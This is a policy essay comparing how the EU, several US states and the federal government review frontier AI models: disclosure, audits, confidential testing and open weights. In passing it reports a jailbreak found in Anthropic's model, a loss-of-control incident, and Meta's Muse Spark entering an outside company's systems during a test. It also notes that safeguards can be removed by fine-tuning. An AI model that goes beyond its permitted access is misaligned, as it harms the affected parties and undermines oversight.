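
The European Union requires developers to disclose much more than California does, but mostly to officials. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must comply with the Act by other means.

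The Code's transparency chapter includes a documentation form covering a model's structure and size, the origins of its training data, and the computing power and energy used. OpenAI left most of these details out of its card for GPT-6 Astra. Under the Code, developers give this information on request to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models, and give a smaller set to companies that build on the model. They need only consider publishing the form, though the Act separately requires them to publish a summary of the training data.

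For models with systemic risk, a developer must also write a Safety and Security Model Report and normally give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the EU market. In the report, the developer must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it made the decision. Outsiders could not find this reasoning in the Astra card, and METR could not get all of it from OpenAI for gpt-oss. The developer does not have to publish the full report, and must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

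The Code also requires testing by qualified independent evaluators. A developer may skip this if the model is at least as safe as a suitable model it has already assessed, or if an early and genuine search finds no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few qualified evaluators. A developer that relies on it must account for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

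Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer of a leading open-weight model must therefore give the AI Office the same kind of risk report as the developer of a hosted one. It must also consider how it will distribute the model and whether its safeguards can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, which should lead it towards worst-case testing. But the Code lifts the duty to guard a model's weights once anyone can download a more capable model, so another developer's release can end that duty.

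The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement powers over these models start in August 2026. For a company with $500 million in revenue, either limit is at least roughly 15 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives companies less time to report an incident. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

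Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Terms.Law (2026), a lawyer's blog, reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law.

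A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's general practice than a particular release. In 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 public in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An auditor who arrived in December could have found out whether the company had followed its framework each time, but it would have been too late to affect any of the three decisions.

California has instead regulated AI auditors before requiring audits. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary, state-approved class called independent verification organisations. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job in which a financial interest would be likely to impair their objectivity.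 Registration was due to become compulsory in 2029, though Newsom has since moved some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Companies may choose to be audited anyway, because an audit can help a developer limit its legal liability.

The governor's order of September 18 could eventually close two gaps in SB 53. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), it told experts to consider changing the law so that independent organisations verify companies' safety reports and a loss of control like the Hugging Face attack counts as a critical incident. The order did not itself make these changes.

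### Confidential review in Washington

The federal government chose to examine models privately. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directed officials to create classified tests of models' hacking ability. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and officials can help choose those partners. Public release could come much later, though news reports often describe the access period as 30 days before public release.

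The framework is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. But on June 12 the government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the company, the flaws it had seen Fable 5 find this way were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that recalling products on these grounds as a general rule would stop nearly all new releases.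 It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a clear and transparent law.

Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reports that researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 on June 26. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and access began returning on July 1, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the technique. The weakness may have deserved a repair, or the repair may only have been a condition of restoring access. Outsiders can't tell which, because they have the company's description of the evidence but not the government's.

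Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary review would have to consider that power.

On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without waiting for an order, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. Chief executive Sam Altman accepted the testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* reports that OpenAI sent officials a list of customers and received feedback, but that the criteria were unclear. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's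 engineers stood by in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9 with the administration's permission, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

The White House kept the finished framework secret. CBS News reports that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even reveal that one took place. Companies left out of the briefings might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

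### What should stay secret

Some of this is best kept from the public, since the test questions could help attackers or let a developer train a model to pass them. Companies may also hand over versions and records they would never publish if officials keep them confidential. Officials can therefore see more than any reader of a system card, and unlike METR with gpt-oss, they have some power to delay a release.

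A secret review gives outsiders very little information. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". From that statement, outsiders can learn that a review happened, but not which abilities the reviewers tested, what result would have worried them, or whether they objected to anything. Outsiders couldn't distinguish a weak review from a rigorous one, and a company could advertise either.

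*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that the government classify its tests but publish the rules for reviewing AI models. Export controls have long worked this way. For example, the government published the encryption key length that required a licence but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish which kinds of ability lead to a review, how long a review can last, the possible outcomes, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and how to appeal. About 100 organisations had early access by August, and nobody had published the reasons for choosing them.

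This compromise is persuasive, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing how long a review lasts or how to appeal. Publishing the threshold is slightly riskier, since a company might try to make its model look weaker than it is, but the government runs the tests itself and can look for that. De Mooy also wants companies to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power. This would protect companies from endless delay, but it makes more sense for a hosted model than for open weights, which nobody can recall if reviewers find a danger after the deadline.

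De Mooy also cites reports that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI's findings on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out later, so any such instruction was not absolute. But those findings did not help outsiders judge the government's private reviews of American models.

### Auditors by December 31

The White House has since asked companies to bring in outside auditors as well. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord created no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding.

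On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim for the board committee to meet by January 31 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor hired on December 31 would have a month before that meeting. The lightest audit level proposed in January takes from weeks to a few months, so some committees may have only preliminary findings to discuss.

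Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. One company could order a thorough inspection and another a brief review of its paperwork, and both could say they had hired an auditor. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, which is independent of the company's managers but still part of the company. Unless the companies publish those reports, or at least what the auditors were allowed to see, the public will learn little more than that an audit took place.

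### Open weights and foreign developers

The confidential federal review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a trade group, the Little Tech Association, against restrictions on Chinese open models, which many American companies use. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from safety review. Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1 entered an outside company's systems during a test, and it would be odd to review that model but not the later version whose weights Meta planned to publish.

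Opponents argue that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. Reviewers can address this objection with worst-case testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. This reply is weak because the developer of a hosted model decides whether to offer fine-tuning and can stop it.

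The other objection is that a government can't enforce a ban on a file that thousands of people already have. MacCarthy replies that most users depend on hosting sites and cloud companies, which American law can reach, so a ban would cut most users off from a dangerous model. It would probably keep the model out of ordinary businesses, but it would do less to stop professional criminals, who can share the file privately and have the strongest reason to look for it. A review before publication would be far more useful than a ban afterwards.

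The United States has no simple way to require a foreign developer to undergo a safety review. MacCarthy proposes making review a condition of access to the American market and seeking narrow, technical cooperation with China. Market access matters to a company that sells a hosted service to Americans, but less to one that gives its weights away. A Chinese laboratory is also unlikely to submit an unreleased model to a process in which the NSA plays a leading part. Similarly, EU rules cover any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, but fines are hard to collect from a company with no staff or assets in the EU.

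Governments can test a foreign model without its developer's consent before the weights are released if a hosted version comes out first, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. But the institutes had no power to stop the release, and governments have no time for such a test if a developer publishes the weights on the first day.
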